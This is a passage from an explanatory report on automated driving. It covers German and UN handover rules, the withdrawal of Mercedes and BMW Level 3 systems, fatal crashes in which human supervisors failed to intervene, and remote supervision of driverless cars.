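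According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. This protects victims even if the driver escapes liability by proving due care. But insurers often fail to recover the money from the manufacturer, because software faults are hard to prove and outsiders have limited access to the data.

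The car's data recorder can help with such disputes. It stores when the system was driving, when it requested a takeover and where the car was, so investigators can establish whether a driver responded late. The Bundesrat had also wanted it to store the reason for each takeover request, since a request caused by a dirty speed sign is less urgent than one caused by an imminent crash. The government rejected this to limit data collection.

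The EU has since addressed part of the problem of proof. Its new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden on victims when technical complexity makes a fault excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### The handover under UN Regulation 157

The international rules that the government had promised, UN Regulation 157, took effect on 22 January 2021. They cover "automated lane keeping systems", which were at first allowed only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h and without changing lanes. Germany proposed allowing lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 permits both.

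The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, is wearing a belt and shows signs of being awake. Drivers who unbuckle or leave the seat will receive a takeover request. The handover then follows a fixed sequence:

| Stage | When | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | As soon as the system detects an unexpected problem, or well before a planned end such as an exit | Warns the driver and stops any film or other entertainment on its screens |
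| Transition | From the request onwards | Keeps driving and may slow down |
| Escalation | After 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the warning and adds one that the driver can feel |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | After 10 seconds at the earliest if the driver has not responded | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | At the end of the manoeuvre | Switches the system off and stays put until a person drives away |

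The driver can end the sequence by taking control at any point before the car stops. After the ten seconds are over, the system keeps driving until somebody takes over or the car has stopped, which is close to what the Bundesrat had asked for in 2017. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

When automated driving has a planned end point, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point. The distance needed grows quickly with speed. The table shows this distance if the driver never responds and the car holds its speed for ten seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s².

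| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 60 km/h in a traffic jam, these distances are manageable, and the cars behind are slow too. At 130 km/h, the car needs half a kilometre of warning before it reaches its limit. If a patch of fog or an unreported breakdown leaves less room, the car has to slow down during the transition or brake harder.

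### Dangers too sudden for a handover

Regulation 157 requires the system to handle dangers that leave no time for a takeover request. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake, with full force if necessary, and may also swerve within its lane. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

The regulation is quite specific about a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. It measures the time to collision, which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The automated car must avoid a crash if

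time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough, and the second allows for a short delay before the brakes take effect. The rule applies if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and it does not slow down further.

If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another vehicle pulls in front of it at 30 km/h, the speed difference is 8.3 metres per second. The limit is then about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of just under nine metres. An average driver who received a takeover request at that moment would start to respond more than 1.5 seconds after the vehicles would have collided.

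Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid only those collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which it defines partly through a model of a careful human driver. The system is still responsible for reacting to a wreck that suddenly appears in the lane, and section 1b does not oblige a driver who is lawfully reading to spot it first.

This arrangement addresses the most serious worry from the takeover experiments, that a distracted person would have to rescue the car within a second or two. It works less well when the system misinterprets a situation. If the car fails to recognise that a police officer is directing traffic off the motorway, nothing prompts it to brake or to ask the driver to take over. The only safeguard left is the driver's duty to notice obvious circumstances. The German rules therefore rely on the system to react but still rely partly on the driver to understand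 the situation, even though the driver is allowed to look away.

### Two approved systems

For more than four years, nobody could use the rights in section 1b on a German road. When the federal government evaluated the law in April 2021, the authorities had not approved any Level 3 car. The government suggested that carmakers had been waiting for Regulation 157, which reached its final form only in mid-2020. They could have applied for an EU exemption before that, but none had done so. The government also thought that carmakers needed a lot of time to finish developing the technology while the requirements were still under discussion.

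Japan's traffic rules for Level 3 took effect in April 2020, almost three years after Germany's, but Japan approved a car sooner. Its rules largely matched the UN criteria. Honda received approval for a car that could drive itself in traffic jams, and announced that sales would begin in March 2021. This suggests that Germany's early start achieved little while there was no technical standard to test a car against.

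Mercedes-Benz then became the first manufacturer to receive approval under Regulation 157, and BMW followed. When the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages asked the federal motor transport authority in April 2026, it had still approved only two Level 3 systems.

| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | S-Class, EQS | 7 Series, i7 |
| Top speed of the system | 60 km/h at first, 95 km/h since 2025 | 60 km/h |
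| Price | About €6,000 extra | About €6,000 extra |

Drive Pilot, the faster of the two systems, could be used at up to 95 km/h only in flowing traffic, in the right-hand lane of a motorway and behind another vehicle, which in Germany is often a lorry. The BMW system, limited to 60 km/h, was useful mainly in traffic jams. The government had predicted in 2017 that manufacturers would not describe their systems more narrowly than necessary, but buyers were still allowed to look away from the road on only a small part of their journeys.

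Nobody outside the companies knows how many people bought the Level 3 option. The motor transport authority counts new S-Class and 7 Series cars, but its figures do not show which of them have the system, and the manufacturers have not published sales of the option. Without the number of cars or the distance they drove in Level 3 mode, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate or tell how often drivers missed a takeover request.

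### Why the manufacturers withdrew them

When Mercedes-Benz presented its new S-Class in January 2026, it said it would not install Level 3 systems in new cars for the time being. BMW also announced in early 2026 that it would drop the Level 3 option from the 7 Series and return to Level 2 assistance.

The reasons for the withdrawal were commercial, according to press reports that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite. BMW said the costs did not match customer demand. The system needed more elaborate sensors and more powerful computers, yet drivers could use it only in a limited area. The cost was apparently out of proportion to demand at Mercedes-Benz too.

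These reasons do not include crashes or failed handovers, and little is known about how the system was used, so the withdrawal does not show whether Level 3 was safe. It does show that few buyers would pay €6,000 for a system that let them look away at low speeds or behind another vehicle. A Level 3 system that could drive at 130 km/h and change lanes might sell better, but it would have to detect problems from much farther away.

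According to the studies and companies that the researchers surveyed, the biggest obstacle to Level 3 and Level 4 cars was the lack of harmonised international rules and technical standards. A manufacturer that can sell such a system in only a few countries has fewer customers over whom to spread the development cost.

Mercedes-Benz is now concentrating on what the trade press calls "Level 2++", an assistance system for dense city traffic and country roads. It works in many more places than Drive Pilot did, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. For private cars, the two companies have gone back to relying on the driver's attention, which Level 3 was meant to make unnecessary.

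### The 2026 amendment

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill of 7 January, replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in sections 1a and 1b and leaves the driver's rights and duties as they were. The bill came as Level 3 cars were disappearing from the catalogues, and it deals mostly with other matters, such as digital driving licences and parking checks.

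The Bundestag, the elected chamber, passed the bill on 26 March without changing this part (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, consented on 8 May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026).

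AUTO BILD's *Punktehandel wird ab 1. Juli hart bestraft!* gives 1 July 2026 as the date changes to the Road Traffic Act took effect. Pappelbaum (2026), in *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026*, gives the same date for another part of the amending act, which extends the deadline for pursuing traffic offences. The new wording of sections 1a and 1b has therefore probably applied since then. People who already own a Mercedes or BMW with a Level 3 system may still look away from the road, but must take over when the system prompts them.

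## Crashes in which the human supervisor failed to step in, 2016 to 2026

With the return to Level 2, buyers of a new Mercedes or BMW must again watch the road while the car does most of the driving. Test drivers in Level 4 prototypes have a similar task. Since 2016, people have died in crashes that such a supervisor could have prevented. Investigators have reconstructed some of these crashes to a tenth of a second, including where the supervisor was looking.

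### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit main road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any pedestrian crossing. Uber's own driving system had been controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, for about 19 minutes. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

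| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 m away |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates | |
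| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| 1.0 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gently |
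| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | – | – | Car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators occasionally encountered pedestrians doing so.

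Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited one second to give itself time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. It did not alert her during that second. If it could no longer avoid the collision afterwards, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

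If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of that second, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 28 km/h. The real benefit would have been smaller, because this estimate ignores the time braking force takes to build up, and Uber had also limited how fast it could build.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control within three seconds when the system signalled that it was switching itself off, but it gave her no alert about Herzberg until a fifth of a second before the impact.

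The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while under the influence of drugs. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but their superiors rarely watched the recordings.

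Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its standard emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

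### Anhui, March 2025

The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 electric car responded much faster than the Uber operator but still died, along with two passengers. On the night of 29 March 2025, the car was travelling on an expressway in Anhui province, China, under Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Shine's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* and the car websites Carscoops and ChinaEVHome each report part of the timeline Xiaomi published, with some overlap.

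| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | System active at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Request to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and brakes at 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers 1 degree to the right and brakes at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h |

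The obstacle was part of roadworks. According to these timestamps, the driver had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives a maximum of three seconds. It compares this with an average response time of 2.3 seconds in American research and with Chinese guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds for a handover.

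The driver took control after about one second, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the takeover experiments. In three seconds, the car would have covered about 89 metres. Even if the driver had braked at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, immediately after taking control, the car would still have hit the barrier at roughly 40 km/h. At 116 km/h, a ten-second warning would have given the driver 322 metres.

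A driver using a Level 2 system is supposed to notice roadworks without a warning, so the late alert explains only part of the crash. The timeline comes from Xiaomi, the manufacturer, and does not show whether the driver was watching the road before the alert or could have seen the barrier in the dark. Police opened an investigation, but no official finding on the cause seems to be public. According to EVMagz, the car was the standard version, which has no lidar, though nobody has established that lidar would have detected the barrier sooner. The OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities responded by tightening the rules for assisted driving.

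### Obstacles that neither car nor driver reacted to

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing a highway at Williston, Florida. The car did not recognise the trailer as an obstacle and gave no warning. Neither the car nor the driver braked. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation contributed to the crash.

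In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Model X steered out of its lane into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The car gave no collision warning. The driver did not brake or steer, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. Investigators again blamed the driver's overreliance on Autopilot, together with his distraction and the system's limitations.

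After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways, uses a camera to track the driver's gaze. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in early 2024 that the camera did not prevent.

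| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (limit) | 120 km/h (113) | 117 km/h (72) |
| Obstacle | Car stopped in the centre lane | Two cars stopped in the left lane, in a work zone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Detection | Unknown, because the module stored no data | Stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level |
| Response of the car | No braking | No braking; a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds at best |
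| Last alerts to watch the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Drunk and probably using a phone |

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 105 km/h. At long range, sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking still worked at higher speeds, but only if the system detected a real obstacle with high confidence. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the system to reach that confidence for a stationary target at night and at high speed.

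The gaze monitor rated both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before their crashes. It alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver looked ahead three times in those last five seconds, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The Philadelphia driver was holding what looked like a phone above the steering wheel, so the camera registered her as looking through the windscreen. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of the driver.

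Investigators concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to notice the hazard and begin to avoid it. They listed distraction and overreliance as causes of both crashes, and alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. They also criticised Ford for letting the car drive itself at 117 km/h through a work zone. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford pointed to the drunk driver and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

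### The Autopilot recall

The US road safety agency NHTSA looked for such patterns in a much larger set of crashes. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 Tesla crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489, for example because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off, and divided the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Crashes | What happened |
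|---|---|
| 211 | The Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| 145 | The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface |
| 111 | The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering |

At least 13 of the crashes in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla Autopilot were fatal, and 14 people died. In 78 cases the driver had at least five seconds to act but did not brake or steer, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA saw a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The system was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but it did too little to keep drivers attentive.

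Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot in December 2023, after NHTSA presented its findings to the company. The remedy was a software update with more effective driver warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update by January 2026.

It is unclear whether the update made drivers more attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, partly because of 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* (2024). Those crashes show that the update did not completely solve the problem. But nobody can tell whether crashes became rarer without knowing how far the cars had driven on Autopilot before and after the update. The agency had apparently not announced a result by December 2026.

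### Cameras that could not see

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still requires the driver to watch the road. It relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust.

In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras' visibility was impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driver had to recognise the danger in poor visibility and realise, without a timely warning, that the system had missed it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

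In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, to an engineering analysis. The earlier Autopilot investigation had led to a recall at that stage. The new analysis seems to have still been open in December.

### The Benavides verdict

The NTSB does not assign blame for crashes, but a Miami jury had to do so for one in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

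In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. It awarded Angulo $23.1 million and the estate of Benavides $19.5 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

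Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief asking the appeals court to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also filed a brief. Its main objection is that the law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by December.

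Unless the appeals court decides otherwise, the verdict means a driver's obvious negligence does not automatically free the manufacturer from liability. The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility for one crash and do not measure how well Autopilot or McGee drove in general.

### The interventions nobody counts

Investigators open a file when a supervisor has failed to prevent a crash, but usually not when a supervisor brakes in time. Their files would therefore contain only failures even if supervisors corrected 99 per cent of a system's dangerous errors.

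Excluding crashes that supervisors cause themselves, a supervised car's crash rate is the rate at which the driving system makes dangerous errors multiplied by the share of those errors that the supervisor misses. The crash rate alone therefore gives little information about either factor.

| | Dangerous errors per million km | Share missed | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software, alert supervisor | 100 | 1% | 1 |
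| Improved software, complacent supervisor | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Research cited by the NTSB found that people detect failures less reliably when a system rarely fails, so improved software that makes a tenth of the errors could realistically leave the roads no safer.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car. In one of the other four, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but these figures include the intervention only because it ended in a smaller crash.

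Uber also asked its operators to tap a tablet icon after taking over, to record whether the situation was potentially hazardous. A published count of those taps would be far more informative than the crash files. California long required companies to report when test drivers took over for safety reasons, but a takeover does not prove that the car would otherwise have crashed. To find out, engineers would have to simulate what the software would have done next.

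For privately owned cars, even the count of crashes is unreliable. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post in an online forum. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and it did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until June 2024. The NTSB concluded that the federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete. Successful interventions are even harder to count, because a driver who touches the brake may be preventing a collision or may simply want more distance.

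Interventions can also contribute to crashes, as in the 111 Autopilot crashes in which the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering. To measure the net benefit of human supervision, researchers would have to subtract such crashes from the ones that supervisors prevent.

### What handover failures prove

In most of these crashes, the machine misjudged the situation and the human did not correct it. Sceptics of automation can rightly conclude that the machine could not have driven alone, and enthusiasts that the human was not a reliable backup, but neither conclusion extends to all machines or all drivers.

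Ford and Tesla sold their systems for use with a person watching the road, so failures without one are unsurprising and are little evidence of how a Level 4 car with different sensors and software would perform. Uber intended its system to drive alone eventually, but it was an early prototype with design faults that engineers could correct. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The engineers already knew the scene their software had to handle, which weakens this evidence.

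It is hard to know whether these crashes would have happened if a human had been driving throughout. The investigators compared the supervisors with an attentive driver, but not every driver is attentive. Long, uneventful trips made it easy for the Uber operator to look away from the road, and she might have put her phone away if she had had to steer. The Philadelphia driver, however, would have been dangerous in any car, with an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 per cent, about twice the legal limit.

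Drivers just ahead of the two Fords, who were presumably steering for themselves, came upon the same stopped cars. One in San Antonio changed lanes in time, while one in Philadelphia swerved around the stopped car but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. These cases show that a human could avoid the stopped cars, but they are also a selected sample, because drivers who hit a stationary car while steering for themselves appear in other files. Determining which is safer would require comparing crash rates for similar trips with and without the system.

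The Volvo simulations suggest a different division of labour. Herzberg would probably have survived if an ordinary driver had been at the wheel with the factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. In that arrangement, the human drives and the machine monitors for lapses, which it can do without getting bored. Uber instead had a human monitor the automated driving and switched off the emergency braking that could have helped.

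The crashes also support the German ethics commission's rule against abrupt handovers, and the Xiaomi crash is close to the situation that the rule was meant to prevent. They do not test the commission's view of dilemmas, because earlier braking or staying in the lane would probably have spared everyone. Engineers at Uber and Ford nevertheless made a moral choice in advance when they accepted a higher risk of missing a real obstacle in exchange for fewer false alarms. People outside the car bore part of that risk without having agreed to it.

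These crashes also do not prove that every automated car needs a supervisor. A supervisor is an unreliable safeguard, but without one, every dangerous error can become a crash unless other road users prevent it. In the invented example, the supervised cars made 10 or 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres but crashed only once. To match that, a driverless car would have to make no more than one such error over the same distance.

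## Driverless cars and their remote supervisors since 2021

When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it stops by itself, and a remote supervisor helps it resume driving. This avoids the sudden handover that came too late in Anhui, but it removes the supervising driver who might have noticed an error the software missed.

The German parliament regulated driverless cars in 2021, in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr set out the details in a 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, which lawmakers last amended in May 2026.

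### Approving the car and its streets

A Level 4 vehicle needs two approvals before it can be registered in Germany. The manufacturer applies to the federal motor transport authority for an operating permit. The keeper, usually the company that runs the service, then specifies the streets it wants to use, and a state authority decides whether to approve them as an operating area. A federal company decides for motorways.

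To get the permit, the manufacturer must run tests that are able to show that the car is safer than vehicles driven by people. The ethics commission's positive balance of risks has thus become a condition of approval, although the ordinance does not specify how much safer the car must be. Testers combine drives in real traffic with simulations and tests on a proving ground. They must try every scenario identified as dangerous in at least three variations.

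The state authority checks whether the car can manage the chosen streets by itself. The service must not put people at significantly greater risk than ordinary local traffic does. The authority disregards unforeseeable circumstances in this assessment. It could hardly do otherwise, but a driver's judgement matters most when something unforeseen happens, and the car and its remote supervisor then have to deal with it.

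### What the car must handle alone

Within its operating area, the car must drive without manual intervention or constant monitoring. It must respond appropriately to unexpected events, even sudden ones. If it can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not put the occupants first.

The test for a vehicle that cuts in is slightly stricter than the similar test for Level 3 cars, because it allows only 0.1 seconds before the car starts to brake. If the speed difference is 30 km/h, the car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is above 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.04 seconds at Level 3. For shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers, the threshold is 1.9 seconds, since hard braking could throw people to the floor. Gentler braking protects these passengers but lengthens the stopping distance, which can put people outside the shuttle at greater risk.

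The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr also requires the car to recognise emergency vehicles, roadworks, worn or missing road markings, and police officers' signals. A Level 4 car must therefore notice by itself an officer waving traffic off the motorway, which a Level 3 driver may have to do. The legal requirement does not ensure that software can do this, and the list does not include a passer-by who stops the traffic after a crash.

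The car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if:

- it reaches the limits of its system or its operating area
- a fault impairs its automated driving
- it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule
- its radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it
- the technical supervisor or a passenger deactivates it

"Deactivating" the car therefore means ordering it to stop. It does not give the passenger or the supervisor control of the steering.

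### How a stopped car gets going again

The technical supervisor is the person who can deactivate the car from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane beside an unbroken centre line. A human driver would probably check for oncoming traffic and drive around the van. The German rules for a Level 4 car prescribe a longer procedure:

1. The car stops in as safe a place as possible and switches on its hazard lights.
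2. It sends the supervisor data about the situation and can propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line.
3. The supervisor approves the proposal or specifies another manoeuvre.
4. The car checks the manoeuvre against the traffic around it at that moment.
5. It carries out the manoeuvre, or refuses and stays in the minimal risk condition if anyone would be in danger.

Before ending the stop, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the stationary car endangers traffic, the operator must remove it from the road immediately and investigate afterwards. After a defect, a person must drive the car until the defect is repaired.

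The procedure divides up the judgements that a driver would otherwise make alone:

| Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Are these streets suitable for this car? | State authority, in advance |
| How should the car respond to sudden danger? | Car |
| Can the journey continue normally? | Car, though the supervisor or a passenger can stop it |
| What does the unusual situation call for? | Supervisor, often on the basis of the car's proposal |
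| Is the approved manoeuvre safe at this moment? | Car |

The software makes the final decision on whether to move, even after the remote supervisor has approved a manoeuvre. At Level 2, by contrast, the human can overrule the system. The software's ability to refuse a manoeuvre protects a cyclist who is outside the supervisor's view or arrives after the approval. But if the software mistakes a cloud of steam for a solid obstacle, it may refuse a harmless manoeuvre, and someone then has to fetch the car.

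The supervisor has time to think because the car has already stopped. This makes understanding an unusual scene, the second of the three abilities, much easier than it is in a handover at 130 km/h. But it helps only if the car recognises that it needs to stop.

### An engineer on call

Technical supervisors in Germany need a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, electrical or automotive engineering. They also need training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for the type of vehicle and a clean enough driving record. They may use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The assistants train with the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test with simulated breakdowns.

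Companies consider these requirements too strict, according to a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, summarised by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. An engineering degree helps in finding out why a car has stopped, but deciding whether it may drive around a van is closer to what any experienced driver does, so the ordinance lets an assistant with a driving licence approve manoeuvres.

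Supervisors also face less legal risk than drivers because they are not presumed to be at fault. They are liable only if the injured person can show that they breached a duty negligently or deliberately. Victims can still claim up to €10 million from the vehicle's keeper for personal injuries.

The ordinance does not limit how many cars one supervisor may look after. Instead, the keeper must prove that someone can deactivate the cars and approve manoeuvres at all times. The authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area if this is no longer guaranteed.

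### Advising a car and driving it from afar

In SAE International's terms, a technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre is a remote assistant, not a remote driver, because the car still drives itself. Under the 2022 ordinance, a person outside the vehicle may steer it only at walking pace and from within six metres, for example to move it out of a gateway.

In July 2025 the federal government issued a separate ordinance on remote driving, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung. It took effect that December for a five-year trial and allows a person in a control centre to drive a vehicle on approved roads. The Berlin company Vay already used remote driving in Las Vegas, where its remote drivers bring rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves.

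In remote driving, a human still judges the car's every movement, so the system does not replace the driver. Remote driving also depends far more on the connection than remote assistance does. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres during a delay of a quarter of a second. An assistant advising a stationary car can tolerate that delay, but a remote driver approaching a pedestrian crossing has to allow for it constantly.

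### Remote staff at Waymo and Cruise

Waymo calls its remote assistants "fleet response" agents. In a 2024 blog post, the company compared contacting them to phoning a friend. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as cones that might close a lane, it sends an agent a question along with its camera images. The agent can answer the question or suggest a path, and the software decides how to use the advice. The car can send the question while it is still moving, unlike in the German procedure.

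In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that agents guide the cars but do not drive them remotely. He also confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey later that month, Waymo said that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The company said the typical transmission delay was about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

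Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, needed more help. The company said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said assistants were connected to a car 2 to 4 per cent of the time. According to Cruise, the cars often requested help before it was certain that they would need it, and many resolved the problem themselves before a person looked at it.

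These are the companies' own figures, and they measure different things. Waymo's staffing ratio could mean that its cars rarely request help, or that they request it often but staff respond very quickly. To judge how much the cars depend on people, researchers would need to know how many requests the cars make per kilometre and how often the human's response changes what the car does.

### Two seconds are too short

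A remote human cannot help in an emergency that lasts two seconds. Suppose a child runs in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h while an agent is already watching that car's cameras. If the connection takes a quarter of a second in total and the agent reacts in 1.5 seconds, the shorter reaction time that the Bundesrat assumed in 2017, only a quarter of a second remains for braking. The car will still be travelling at about 48 km/h when the two seconds end.

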